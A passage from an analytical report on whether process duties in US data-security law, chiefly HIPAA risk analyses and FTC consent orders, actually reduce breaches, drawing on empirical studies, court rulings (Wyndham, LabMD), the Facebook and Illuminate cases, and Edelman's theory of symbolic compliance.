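This is weak evidence against the Omnibus Rule. The rule took effect in every state at once, so comparing states can show only whether it worked differently in the stricter ones. And the study measured how many people each breach affected, not how many breaches occurred. If the rule prevented many small breaches, the average size of the remaining ones would rise even though the rule had worked.

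Yaraghi and Gopal's study is the most direct test of the three. It gives some reason to think that extending the duties reduced breaches among business associates for a few years, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. None of the three studies shows that doing risk analyses made organisations safer.

### Attestation and symbolic adoption

The federal programme that promoted electronic records comes closer to testing risk analysis itself. To receive its incentive payments, hospitals had to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of electronic records, which required conducting or reviewing a security risk analysis. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups.

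Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but saw no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders.

Hospitals may have fixed the obvious problems to qualify for the money and then lost interest, which would explain why the benefit was short-lived. The initial rise in accidental breaches could mean that staff were struggling with new systems, or that hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes. But attestation also required many changes unrelated to risk analysis, and hospitals chose when to attest, so those that attested early may have been better managed in ways that matching could not capture.

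*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, suggests that a legal requirement can weaken the benefit of security spending. It compared healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure with those that invested afterwards. Early investment was associated with fewer later failures, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment.

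If that pattern is causal, a process duty will achieve less than the record of voluntary adopters suggests. Organisations that volunteer probably choose safeguards that suit them and maintain them carefully, while those under pressure may buy whatever satisfies the regulator. But the volunteers may have done better only because they had more capable staff. Even if required spending brings a smaller benefit, it could still be worthwhile.

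In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) compared real and symbolic adoption more directly, with data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into "substantive" adopters, which integrate security technology into their daily work, and "symbolic" adopters, which acquire it mainly to appear legitimate. More security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and it was less effective at symbolic adopters.

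This fits OCR's audits, in which some organisations sent vendor records without an analysis. However, the researchers used a model to infer the two groups, partly from characteristics such as size, age and for-profit status, and did not observe how staff at each hospital used the technology. Smaller hospitals were more likely to count as symbolic adopters, so the label may partly reflect a shortage of money or expert staff, and hospitals with that shortage might need help more than a penalty.

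### Change Healthcare's missing login check

A shortage of money does not explain the largest health data breach on record. Change Healthcare, which processes claims between healthcare providers and insurers, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest companies in the United States. In February 2024, attackers infected Change's systems with ransomware, which disrupted payments and prescriptions across the country. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026), Change reported in its final notification, 20 months after the attack, that the breach affected 192.7 million people.

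UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in May 2024 that the attackers got in by using stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. A stolen password was the highest-rated risk in Hazel's analysis. The Security Rule does not mention a second login check, but a stolen password is among the most foreseeable risks that it requires organisations to reduce.

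The missing check does not show whether Change failed to assess the risk or assessed it and did not act. It does show that a large company can be subject to the Security Rule for years and still lack a basic safeguard in places that need it. OCR's investigators often found in 2024 that other organisations had added a second login check only after a breach, and it was among the improvements that organisations most commonly reported making afterwards.

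Witty also told Congress that UnitedHealth's policy was to require a second proof of identity on all systems accessible from outside the company. An auditor would have discovered that the portal didn't follow this policy by trying to log in, but not by reading the policy.

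## How did the FTC define reasonable security case by case?

OCR often penalises organisations for a missing risk analysis, whereas the FTC has more often accused companies of lacking safeguards, such as encryption for card numbers. The FTC has no general security rule, so it has worked out what counts as reasonable security case by case, using the ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

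### Deception and unfairness

A company breaks the ban on deception if it says, omits or does something important that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. In data security, this usually means breaking a promise. For example, *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a ruling by the Third Circuit federal appeals court, involved a hotel company whose privacy policy told customers that it followed "industry standard practices" and used encryption and firewalls. The FTC alleged that the company had not done so.

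In a deception case, the FTC doesn't have to prove how much security the law requires, because the company's own promises set the standard. This creates the same problem as California's SB 53, since a company can lower the standard it is held to by promising less.

The ban on unfairness applies regardless of what a company has promised. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, traces this test to a political backlash. In 1978, the FTC tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Congress cut off the agency's funding for several days. In 1980, the FTC dropped immorality as a factor and defined the kind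 of injury it had to show. Congress later wrote that definition into the statute.

The Third Circuit reads the test as a cost-benefit analysis, close to the Hand formula for negligence. A court weighs the probability and size of the harms to consumers at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers.

Suppose an online shop called Rowan stores card numbers for 50,000 customers, and a theft would cost each customer $40 on average, or $2 million in total. Firewalls costing $30,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 4% to 1%, reducing customers' expected losses from $80,000 a year to $20,000. Without the firewalls, Rowan saves $30,000 a year by exposing its customers to an extra $60,000 of expected losses, which they cannot avoid because they cannot inspect its network.

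The FTC could treat this as unfair before anyone had stolen a card number, because the statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. But in practice, nobody would know Rowan's 4% and 1% so exactly.

### What the FTC alleged in 44 complaints

*"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is the best overview of how the FTC has applied these tests. The researchers started with 306 consumer protection cases tagged "privacy and security" in the FTC's online library and kept 47, dating from 2002 to 2024, that involved a weakness in a computer system or a break-in by an outsider. They excluded cases of physical theft, careless disposal and misuse by insiders, and any case the FTC brought partly under another law.

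Three of the 47 concerned a specific false claim, such as saying that a product used a type of encryption it lacked. In the other 44, the FTC accused the company of failing to provide "reasonable" security. The table shows how often it alleged some of the main failures.

| Alleged failure | Complaints, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Storing data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known weaknesses unfixed | 17 |
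| Poor monitoring or control of network access | 14 |
| Inadequate staff training | 12 |
| Inadequate testing or auditing | 11 |
| Weak passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data without a need for it | 10 |
| Missing or inadequate written security programme | 10 |
| No second proof of identity at login | 3 |

The FTC alleged unencrypted storage twice as often as a missing or inadequate written programme. The real gap may be wider, because DFRLab names only eight different companies in the written-programme category. Six of them also appear in its lists of technical failures, and the other two faced allegations about staff training. The FTC does not seem to have brought any of these cases over the written programme alone.

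On these counts, the FTC has enforced substance more than process, although the two overlap. Testing, for example, is one way a company discovers its risks, so a failure to test is partly a failure to assess risk. But the FTC usually asked whether the company had tested its systems rather than whether it had a document about testing.

The counts show what the FTC chose to allege, not which failures are most common or most damaging. With a few dozen staff in its privacy division, the agency has resolved only a few of these cases a year, and it has to choose ones that will serve as a warning to other companies.

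The FTC has typically argued that a security failure was unreasonable because the company could have foreseen the danger and prevented it cheaply. In its case against the clothing company Guess, it said security experts had been warning about similar attacks on websites since at least 1997. It told TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected devices, that free software to protect stored passwords had existed since 2008. Against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, it cited its own earlier complaint against Uber. Such evidence stands in for the numbers in the Hand formula. Warnings and past attacks suggest that harm is likely, and free tools show that the burden of preventing it is small.

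From its 2002 case against Microsoft onwards, the FTC's complaints accused companies of particular failures, but its settlements typically ordered them to run a general process of identifying risks and choosing safeguards. This mismatch caused little trouble until a company refused to settle and challenged its order in court.

### Wyndham and fair notice

Wyndham had challenged the FTC's power to bring such a case at all. About 90 independently owned hotels used Wyndham's name and connected to its network. According to the FTC, Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text and failed to put firewalls between the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Another hotel's operating system had gone more than three years without a security update.

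Hackers broke into Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. In the first attack, they guessed usernames and passwords until they got into an administrator's account. Wyndham did not monitor its network afterward for the malware they had used, and the FTC said the second attack went unnoticed for two months. In total, the hackers took card information from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

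Wyndham argued that a business does not treat customers unfairly when it is the victim of a crime. Otherwise, it said, the FTC could sue supermarkets for being sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The Third Circuit answered that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its banana peels.

Wyndham's more serious argument was about fair notice. Under the US Constitution, the government may not punish people under a law that fails to warn them what it prohibits. Wyndham said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required, and that the FTC had never told companies.

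Courts apply that demanding standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law, because outsiders find it harder to predict what an agency will decide. But Wyndham had insisted seven times that the FTC had issued no interpretation deserving deference. The court therefore interpreted the statute itself and asked only whether Wyndham had fair notice of its meaning. That requirement is easier to meet, because a civil law regulating business gives fair notice unless it is so vague that it sets no standard at all. The court found the cost-benefit test precise enough, even though some borderline cases would be hard to predict.

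Wyndham's case was not borderline. The FTC accused it of having no firewalls at critical points and no encryption for certain files, rather than weak versions of these protections. After two attacks, Wyndham had reason to know that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that recommended firewalls and strong passwords, and the allegations in its 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions closely matched those against Wyndham.

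In its ruling, the court assumed that the FTC's allegations were true and did not decide whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair. It also agreed that consent orders did little to help Wyndham work out what the law required, and acknowledged that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult these documents, its lawyer could give no example.

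### LabMD and the two experts

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had a security programme and a policy against unauthorised software, but in 2005 a file-sharing program called LimeWire was installed on its billing manager's computer. The manager had set the program to share a folder that, from July 2007 to May 2008, contained a 1,718-page file with personal information about 9,300 people. Any of the file-sharing network's millions of users could have downloaded the file.

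Tiversa, a data-security company, did so in February 2008 and then tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. Tiversa had also shared it with a university researcher, but the FTC had no evidence that anyone had misused it.

The FTC brought a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency had not shown that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. They held that the disclosure was itself a harm to privacy and that exposing the file was likely to cause substantial injury. According to Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC*, the commissioners reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely.

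The commissioners ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme for at least 20 years. LabMD appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in 2018.

Tjoflat, writing for the court, treated the FTC's case as essentially one of negligence. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but held that the order was unenforceable. Tjoflat imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out a safeguard, "x". In his example, LabMD's expert says a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert says it does. Because the order neither mentions x nor explains what "reasonably designed" means, the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

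If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, the agency could return to demand another security measure, and then another. The judge would be adding new duties at hearings meant to decide whether LabMD had broken existing ones. The FTC and the judge would in effect be managing LabMD, as its chief executive and operating officer.

The vagueness mattered because a company that broke an FTC order could be fined up to $41,484 per violation or per day. DFRLab points out that companies generally face no fine for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's main way of recovering money for consumers in such cases. Most of the FTC's power to penalise a company therefore comes from the order, and the agency cannot use that power if the order is too vague to enforce.

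According to TeachPrivacy, the Eleventh Circuit seems to have avoided a direct conflict with the Third by not deciding whether LabMD's security was unfair. The rulings are also easier to reconcile because the companies disputed different things. Wyndham argued over whether the law had given it enough warning about its past conduct, while LabMD challenged an order governing what it did in the future.

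The two-experts argument also has limits, because judges and juries in negligence cases regularly choose between experts who disagree about reasonable care. But a negligence plaintiff only has to show that the defendant was more likely than not careless. To have LabMD held in contempt of a court order, the FTC would need clear and convincing evidence, which is hard to provide when the order itself does not specify what security is reasonable.

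A court can judge compliance only if the order is specific enough to compare with what the company did. An order to encrypt all stored patient data by a certain date is specific enough, because an inspection could show whether LabMD had done it. So is an order to write a risk assessment every year, although the court could confirm only that the document existed. If the order required a good risk assessment, the two experts could again disagree about whether the company had complied, unless the order also listed what the assessment had to cover, such as every place where the company stored data.

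The version of a risk-assessment duty that is easiest to enforce is therefore the least useful. Orders that require particular safeguards are easy to enforce, but they leave other risks unaddressed. Tjoflat suggested, for example, that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs, which would have done nothing about LabMD's other weaknesses. The FTC responded to the ruling by writing more specific orders while keeping the general duty to manage risk.

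### Named controls in the Safeguards Rule

The FTC does have a detailed security rule for one part of the economy. Since 2003, its Safeguards Rule has applied to financial firms other than banks, including car dealers, payday lenders and mortgage brokers. The rule originally imposed a process duty much like HIPAA's, requiring firms to have a written security programme, identify foreseeable risks, choose safeguards to control them, and test the most important safeguards.

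The FTC amended the rule in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). Firms must now produce a written risk assessment that meets specific criteria for its contents. Their safeguards must cover subjects including encryption, access controls, secure disposal and an incident response plan. One qualified person must be in charge of the programme, and the board must receive regular reports. Some provisions were due to apply from December 2022, but the FTC delayed parts of the rule that November in a notice also called *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2022).

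Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the written assessment, the incident plan and the board reports, but not from encryption. A lender with 4,000 customers can therefore skip the written assessment but generally has to encrypt its data. By contrast, HIPAA requires Hazel, the hypothetical clinic with 4,000 patients, to document a risk analysis but lets it decide that encrypting a particular device would not be reasonable.

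The commissioners approved the amendments three to two, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Updates Safeguards Rule for Consumer Financial Information* (2021). Supporters said the new rule would "meet the challenges of today's security environment", as *FTC Releases Detailed Information Security Requirements and Proposes Breach Notification* reports. Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter pointed to the breach at Equifax, a credit bureau that the old rule had covered. The FTC also said the more detailed rule would give firms better guidance, board reports would help security teams get the resources they needed, and firms could still fit their programmes to their size and risks.

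In their dissent, *Joint Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021), the two commissioners replied that nobody had produced data showing that the old rule was failing or that the new one would work. They feared that firms would spend limited money on meeting a checklist instead of on their own most serious risks. They also found it ironic to require a risk assessment and then make firms put listed precautions ahead of whatever the assessment found. They argued that Equifax was a poor model for a small lender. Even Consumer Reports, which broadly supported the amendments, was not sure they would have prevented the Equifax breach, though other consumer groups thought they would have.

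Phillips and Wilson were right about the missing data. The FTC had borrowed heavily from a 2016 New York rule, and the state's regulator said the rule had improved security but gave no figures. But the dissenters had no data showing that the flexible rule worked either. Their irony argument is strongest for costly measures that a particular firm may not need, and much weaker for a basic safeguard such as the second login check that Change Healthcare lacked.

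### Can a company know the standard in advance?

Without a list like the one in the Safeguards Rule, a company has to infer the standard from the FTC's complaints against others. In those complaints, the FTC often lists several failures and alleges that, "taken together", they were unreasonable, without saying whether any one would have been enough. Most companies settle, so courts rarely decide whether the FTC was right. With forty-seven cases in more than two decades, many technologies and industries also have few relevant examples.

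Defenders of the case-by-case approach reply that a fixed list would soon be out of date. In 1914, a Senate committee working on the original FTC Act declined to list unfair practices, reasoning that if it banned 20, businesses could invent others. Likewise, nobody writing a security standard in 2002 could have anticipated that companies would leave the keys to their cloud storage in shared code, as the FTC later alleged Drizly did.

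The fair-notice objection is strongest where experts disagree and weaker for many of the failures the FTC has alleged. Nine of the complaints in DFRLab's study concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website to make it reveal or change data. The FTC was bringing such cases in 2003 and was still bringing them two decades later, when companies could hardly claim they lacked notice. The repetition also suggests that publishing complaints against a few companies does not reliably change what others do.

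The FTC's advice on passwords shows both an advantage and a drawback of a standard that can change. Between 2008 and 2011, the FTC faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords regularly, and in 2013 it listed regular changes among the common measures that LabMD had failed to require. In 2016, an FTC blog post urged organisations to rethink the practice because research suggested that it did not improve security, and none of the later complaints that DFRLab studied faulted a company for lacking it. A company that followed the earlier complaints would have spent years enforcing a rule that did little good, but the FTC might have taken much longer to drop the rule if it had written it into a regulation.

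## Did the FTC's orders make companies more secure?

The FTC's orders let it fine companies for poor security, which it mostly can't do otherwise. It is much less clear that the orders prevented breaches. The outside assessors who monitored compliance often tested very little. Facebook's assessor gave it three favourable opinions during years when, according to the FTC, Facebook was violating its order.

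### What an order requires

A company that settles with the FTC usually accepts a consent order, and until 2019 most data-security orders had similar terms. TRENDnet, whose home cameras had a flaw that let strangers watch live video, signed a typical one. According to JD Supra's *FTC Announces First Settlement Involving Privacy and the "Internet of Things"*, the company agreed to stop misrepresenting its security and to run a fully documented security programme. An outside assessor would review the programme at the start and then every two years for 20 years.

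The programme is a duty to follow a process. Facebook's 2012 order, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), covered privacy rather than security, but it shows the usual steps. Facebook had to identify foreseeable risks, judge whether its existing safeguards were sufficient, add reasonable controls, test them, and adjust the programme based on the results. The assessor then had to certify that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

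Most companies pay no fine when they sign an FTC order, because only certain laws, such as the children's online privacy law, let the FTC penalise a first offence. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that the government can seek fines for breaking an FTC administrative order without showing that any consumer suffered harm. In 2019, the maximum fine was $42,530 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation.

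Rowan, the hypothetical online shop that saved $30,000 a year by going without firewalls, faces an expected fine of zero before it signs an order, however likely the FTC is to catch it. If an order then requires firewalls, a year without them could cost Rowan up to $15.5 million in fines. Even a 1% chance of paying that much makes the expected fine $155,000 a year, about five times the cost of the firewalls.

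Companies that have not signed an order have a weaker incentive to improve their security. The prospect of 20 years of supervision may worry them. Jim Kohm, an FTC enforcement official, predicted in 2011 that each outside review of Google or Facebook would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the FTC resolves only a few security cases a year, and a company that expects never to attract its attention can ignore that cost.

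### What the assessors checked

The companies chose and paid their own assessors, subject to FTC approval. Google and Facebook both hired the accounting firm PwC. Terrell McSweeny, then an FTC commissioner, admitted in the Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy* that making these reviews truly independent was a struggle.

Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, studied the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments. Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether it had a written privacy programme, staff assigned to it, and a process for assessing risk. The assessor looked for evidence such as a published privacy policy, training for some employees, and a form that managers filled in when a privacy issue arose. A company could have all of these and still collect data that its users believed was private.

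Both companies had chosen an attestation, a review in which management describes its controls and selects the criteria, and the assessor gives an opinion on that description. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. The assessor confirms that the company met the criteria, but readers don't know how demanding they were.

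An assessor cannot tell from a written policy alone whether a company follows it, as with Change Healthcare's remote-access portal. PwC said it had tested each of Google's controls, but accountants can count asking employees questions as a "test." According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), the accounting standards PwC used for Facebook require only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, so a written policy often counts as evidence.

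Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had raised similar concerns in 2016 after examining reports on TRENDnet and Google. He argued, in the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, that policymakers mistake assessments for formal audits, which lets the FTC and the companies present the assessments as more effective than they are. He also doubted that one short report could cover everything Google did with people's data, from email to self-driving cars.

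Outsiders cannot tell how thorough the assessments were, because the FTC blacked out large parts of the reports before releasing them. Dark Reading's *Google Privacy Audit Leaves Lingering Questions* lists subjects missing from the released version of Google's first assessment, including how Google assessed privacy risks and tested its safeguards. Gray's criticism is therefore based on incomplete documents, and PwC may have done more than they show. The FTC could read the full versions of the reports it received, but Gray notes that some orders, including Facebook's, required a company to submit later assessments only if the FTC asked for them.

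The FTC could have got better assessments without a new law. Gray thinks a sufficiently detailed attestation would be much like an audit, and the FTC had some power to require that much detail. In 2017, the government accused Upromise, which ran a college-savings rewards programme, of breaking an FTC order, partly by submitting assessments that were too narrow. The resulting settlement let the FTC approve the scope and design of the next assessment in advance.

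### How Facebook passed its assessments

When someone installed an app on Facebook, its developer could also collect data about that person's friends, including friends who had limited their posts to people they knew. In its first case against Facebook, the FTC alleged that this made the company's privacy settings deceptive. Facebook settled in 2011, and the order became final in August 2012.

The order forbade Facebook from misleading users about the sharing, but not the sharing itself. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy settings page that friends could pass a user's information to apps. According to the Justice Department's complaint, Facebook removed the warning about four months after the order took effect but kept sharing the data. In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would end the practice, but it privately let dozens of developers keep receiving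 the data, some until June 2018.

PwC did find one relevant weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. Facebook gave makers of phones and other devices access to profile data if they certified that they would handle it properly. PwC warned that Facebook had little evidence that it checked whether they did, which made it harder to spot devices that ignored users' privacy settings. For the next two assessments, Facebook replaced this control with one that measured whether manufacturers had agreed to its data policy, and PwC reported no exceptions. MLex reported this, citing a 2018 letter from Facebook to Senator Ron Wyden.

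This is one of the clearest examples of symbolic compliance in the public record. The assessor found a real gap, and the company closed it on paper by changing what the assessor would measure. The FTC had received the 2013 warning, so it could have asked why the control had changed.

Meanwhile, a researcher had used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The SEC (2019), which regulates what companies tell investors, alleged that Facebook knew of the sale by December 2015. PwC's third assessment covered a period that included that month and ended in February 2017. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that PwC again concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective, "based upon" the programme described in management's own assertion.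 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018) says the redacted version of the assessment it obtained gave the public no warning of the problem. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after journalists exposed the sale.

Facebook shared the blame with PwC. The complaint alleges that Facebook never told its assessor that it was more lenient with developers who broke its rules if they brought in money. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) describes internal documents under which Facebook would let apps keep collecting excessive data if they spent enough on advertising, and cut them off if they spent less. An assessor could have discovered this by comparing how Facebook had treated a sample of offending apps.

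In July 2019, the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and then the largest privacy penalty ever. This was well above the nine-figure fine that Hoofnagle had estimated three years earlier would be needed to change a dominant platform's behaviour.

The law gave little guidance on the right penalty. Gray points out that the maximum depends on whether a court counts days or individual violations, and that the government generally has five years to sue. Facebook's maximum penalty would have been about $78 million for five years of a single continuing violation, but $425 billion if a court had counted ten million deceived users separately. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, defended the settlement as far more than the FTC could have expected to win at trial.

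Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against it, thought Facebook might have owed much more and objected that nobody had calculated how much the company had gained from the violations. He also criticised the new order for letting Facebook decide how much data to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail".

The Facebook case shows that a company can produce every document its order requires while continuing the conduct that led to the order. The process duty failed to prevent the violations, but the FTC could seek civil penalties for them only because of the order. The case didn't involve hackers breaking into Facebook's systems, so it provides little evidence about whether orders help keep hackers out.

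### Stricter orders since 2019

The FTC was already rewriting its standard order by the time of the Facebook settlement. It had held a hearing on the subject in December 2018, six months after the appeals court threw out its order against LabMD as too vague. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020) describes the changes that appeared in seven orders in 2019. Smith ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time.

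The new orders still require a general security programme, but they also name safeguards that address the failures alleged in the complaint, such as encryption, access controls or prompt software updates. Later orders have continued this approach. FTC staff cite the orders against Drizly and the education company Chegg, under which employees must log in with a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key.

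Assessors must now identify the evidence for their conclusions, including samples they chose themselves, interviews and documents. They must keep their working papers and cannot withhold them from the FTC by claiming certain legal privileges. The FTC can reject an assessor every two years. The company still hires and pays the assessor, so the conflict of interest remains, but an assessor who does poor work now risks losing the job.

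Senior officers must certify each year that the company is complying, and the board must receive the written programme. Facebook's 2019 order goes further by requiring Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter and making him personally subject to civil and criminal penalties for false certifications. It also addresses earlier failures by barring the assessor from relying mainly on management's assertions and barring Facebook from misleading the assessor.

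These changes should make orders easier to enforce, but there is little evidence yet that they make companies safer. Smith cites a 2013 study as finding that breaches were 35% less likely when a company's security chief belonged to the top management team and had access to the board. But the passage he quotes from the study concerns an IT executive, not specifically a security chief, and reported breaches rather than actual ones. Companies that promote such an executive voluntarily may also care more about security than companies that do so under an order.

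Facebook's later record is mixed at best. According to Tech Policy Press, the FTC alleged in May 2023 that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the new order and had misled parents about its Messenger Kids app. Closer supervision may have helped the FTC find these problems, so the allegations don't show that the stricter order worked worse than the old one.

### Broken orders and the missing comparison

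Several companies, including Facebook, have paid for breaking an order. Google signed its order in 2011, and within a year the FTC accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google paid more than $22 million. The FTC acted after a report in The Wall Street Journal. In its assessment for the same period, PwC described a comprehensive privacy programme and, at least in the public version, did not mention Safari.

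LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, paid $100 million in 2015 to settle claims that it had broken a 2010 court order, partly by failing to maintain a proper security programme. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented. According to Gray, she thought the FTC should not fault a company's security after an outside assessor had approved it. If the FTC had accepted that view, a weak assessment that missed LifeLock's problems would also have protected the company from liability for them.

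Twitter accepted an order in 2011 after hackers gained control of accounts. In 2022, it paid $150 million because it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then used them to target advertising. Twitter's violation, like Google's, was about honesty and the use of data, so neither case shows that the company failed to improve its defences against hackers.

Counting violations can make the FTC's orders look either worse or better than they are. Repeat violations make news, but a company that signs an order, repairs its systems and avoids another breach does not. Suppose 60 companies are under orders and the FTC later penalises six of them. The other 54 may all have improved, or many may have broken their orders without anyone noticing. The second possibility is realistic, since journalists rather than assessors prompted the cases against Google and Facebook.

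Comparing these companies with the average firm could understate the orders' effect, because the FTC chose companies where something had gone wrong, and they may have been riskier to begin with. A simple comparison of the years before and after an order would instead overstate it. Companies often sign soon after a serious breach, and many would fix the weakness and have fewer breaches over the next few years even if the FTC did nothing.

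Neither Smith nor Gray cites a study that isolates the effect of an order on breaches or security spending. A better test would compare companies under orders with similar companies that the FTC investigated after a breach but did not charge. This comparison would still be imperfect, because the FTC presumably drops cases where it finds better security.

Gray describes an FTC review, published in 2017, of the results of 89 orders that imposed conditions on mergers. For 50 of them, the agency did detailed case studies using interviews and data from nearly 200 businesses. Gray urged it to examine its privacy orders as closely. In 2015, three years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC's inspector general had reviewed the consumer protection bureau and reported no problem with its oversight of privacy orders.

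Any improvement is also hard to credit to the FTC because companies had other influences. In the cover letter to its first assessment, Facebook said that a review by Ireland's data regulator in 2011 and 2012 had given its privacy work a "substantial boost". Gray says the Irish regulator had required 45 specific changes. Facebook's account is self-interested, but it suggests that some of what PwC praised may have resulted from the Irish regulator's more precise demands.

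### Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education provides software to schools and stores student information. A hacker broke in at the end of 2021 and obtained data on 10.1 million students, including some health information. The FTC alleged that a vendor had warned Illuminate about numerous weaknesses almost two years earlier and that the company had not adequately fixed them. M.D. Anderson had likewise assessed its risks but not adequately acted on them.

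The attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York settled with Illuminate in November 2025 for $5.1 million. The FTC proposed its own order the next month and finalised a modified version, with no fine, on June 5, 2026. *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* (Marashlian, 2025) compares the state settlements with the FTC's original proposal and calls the federal approach "light-touch".

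California received $3.25 million of the money, or about $7.50 for each affected student in the state. Its settlement also requires Illuminate to check every quarter that only current employees have working logins, to keep backup databases separate from active ones, and to remind school districts to review the data it holds for them. Connecticut requires penetration tests, in which experts try to break into the company's systems.

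The FTC's proposal relied more on the general model of a security programme, outside assessments every two years and annual certification by the company's security chief. These requirements would last ten years instead of the traditional 20. Marashlian suggests that the agency's priorities or limited resources may explain its restraint. A simpler explanation for the lack of a fine is that the FTC could not have fined Illuminate for a first offence, while the states could use their own laws.

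The FTC has settled cases without requiring any payment. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020) objected that the FTC's settlement with the video-call company Zoom included no money and no help for the people affected. A company that settles on such terms pays the FTC nothing for its first violation, although it must still pay for the new security programme and may face action by states or private lawsuits.

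However, the FTC's order against Illuminate requires more than paperwork. The company must delete personal information it does not need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the FTC strengthened these requirements after public comments. Deletion reduces what a hacker can steal from Illuminate, even if the company's risk assessments are poor.

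The states' penalties and duties now overlap with the FTC's order. If Illuminate avoids another breach, it will be hard to tell whether the fines, the penetration tests, the data deletion or the embarrassment of the first breach prevented it.

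## What separates a process duty that changes practice from one that produces paperwork?

A process duty is most likely to change practice when outsiders can check what a company does, and when ignoring a known risk costs the company more than fixing it. The evidence for this is uneven, and some of the best comes from employment and pollution law, where researchers have studied similar duties for longer than in data security.

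### How a vague duty becomes a policy and an office

The sociologist Lauren Edelman built the leading theory of symbolic compliance on US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it or listing what an employer had to do to prevent it. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and creating complaint procedures. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) traces how these arrangements spread, using a survey of 346 organisations.

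Policies and offices suited employers because outsiders could see them and they left managers largely free to hire and promote as before. Personnel managers and lawyers came to treat them as what the law required, and judges eventually did the same. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges grew more willing over time to infer from the mere presence of these policies and offices that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the employers whose conduct the law was supposed to change had come to define what it meant.

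An equal-opportunity office with enough authority can protect workers, and Edelman did not argue that every such office is a sham. But a court that checks only whether an office exists will not find out whether it protects workers.

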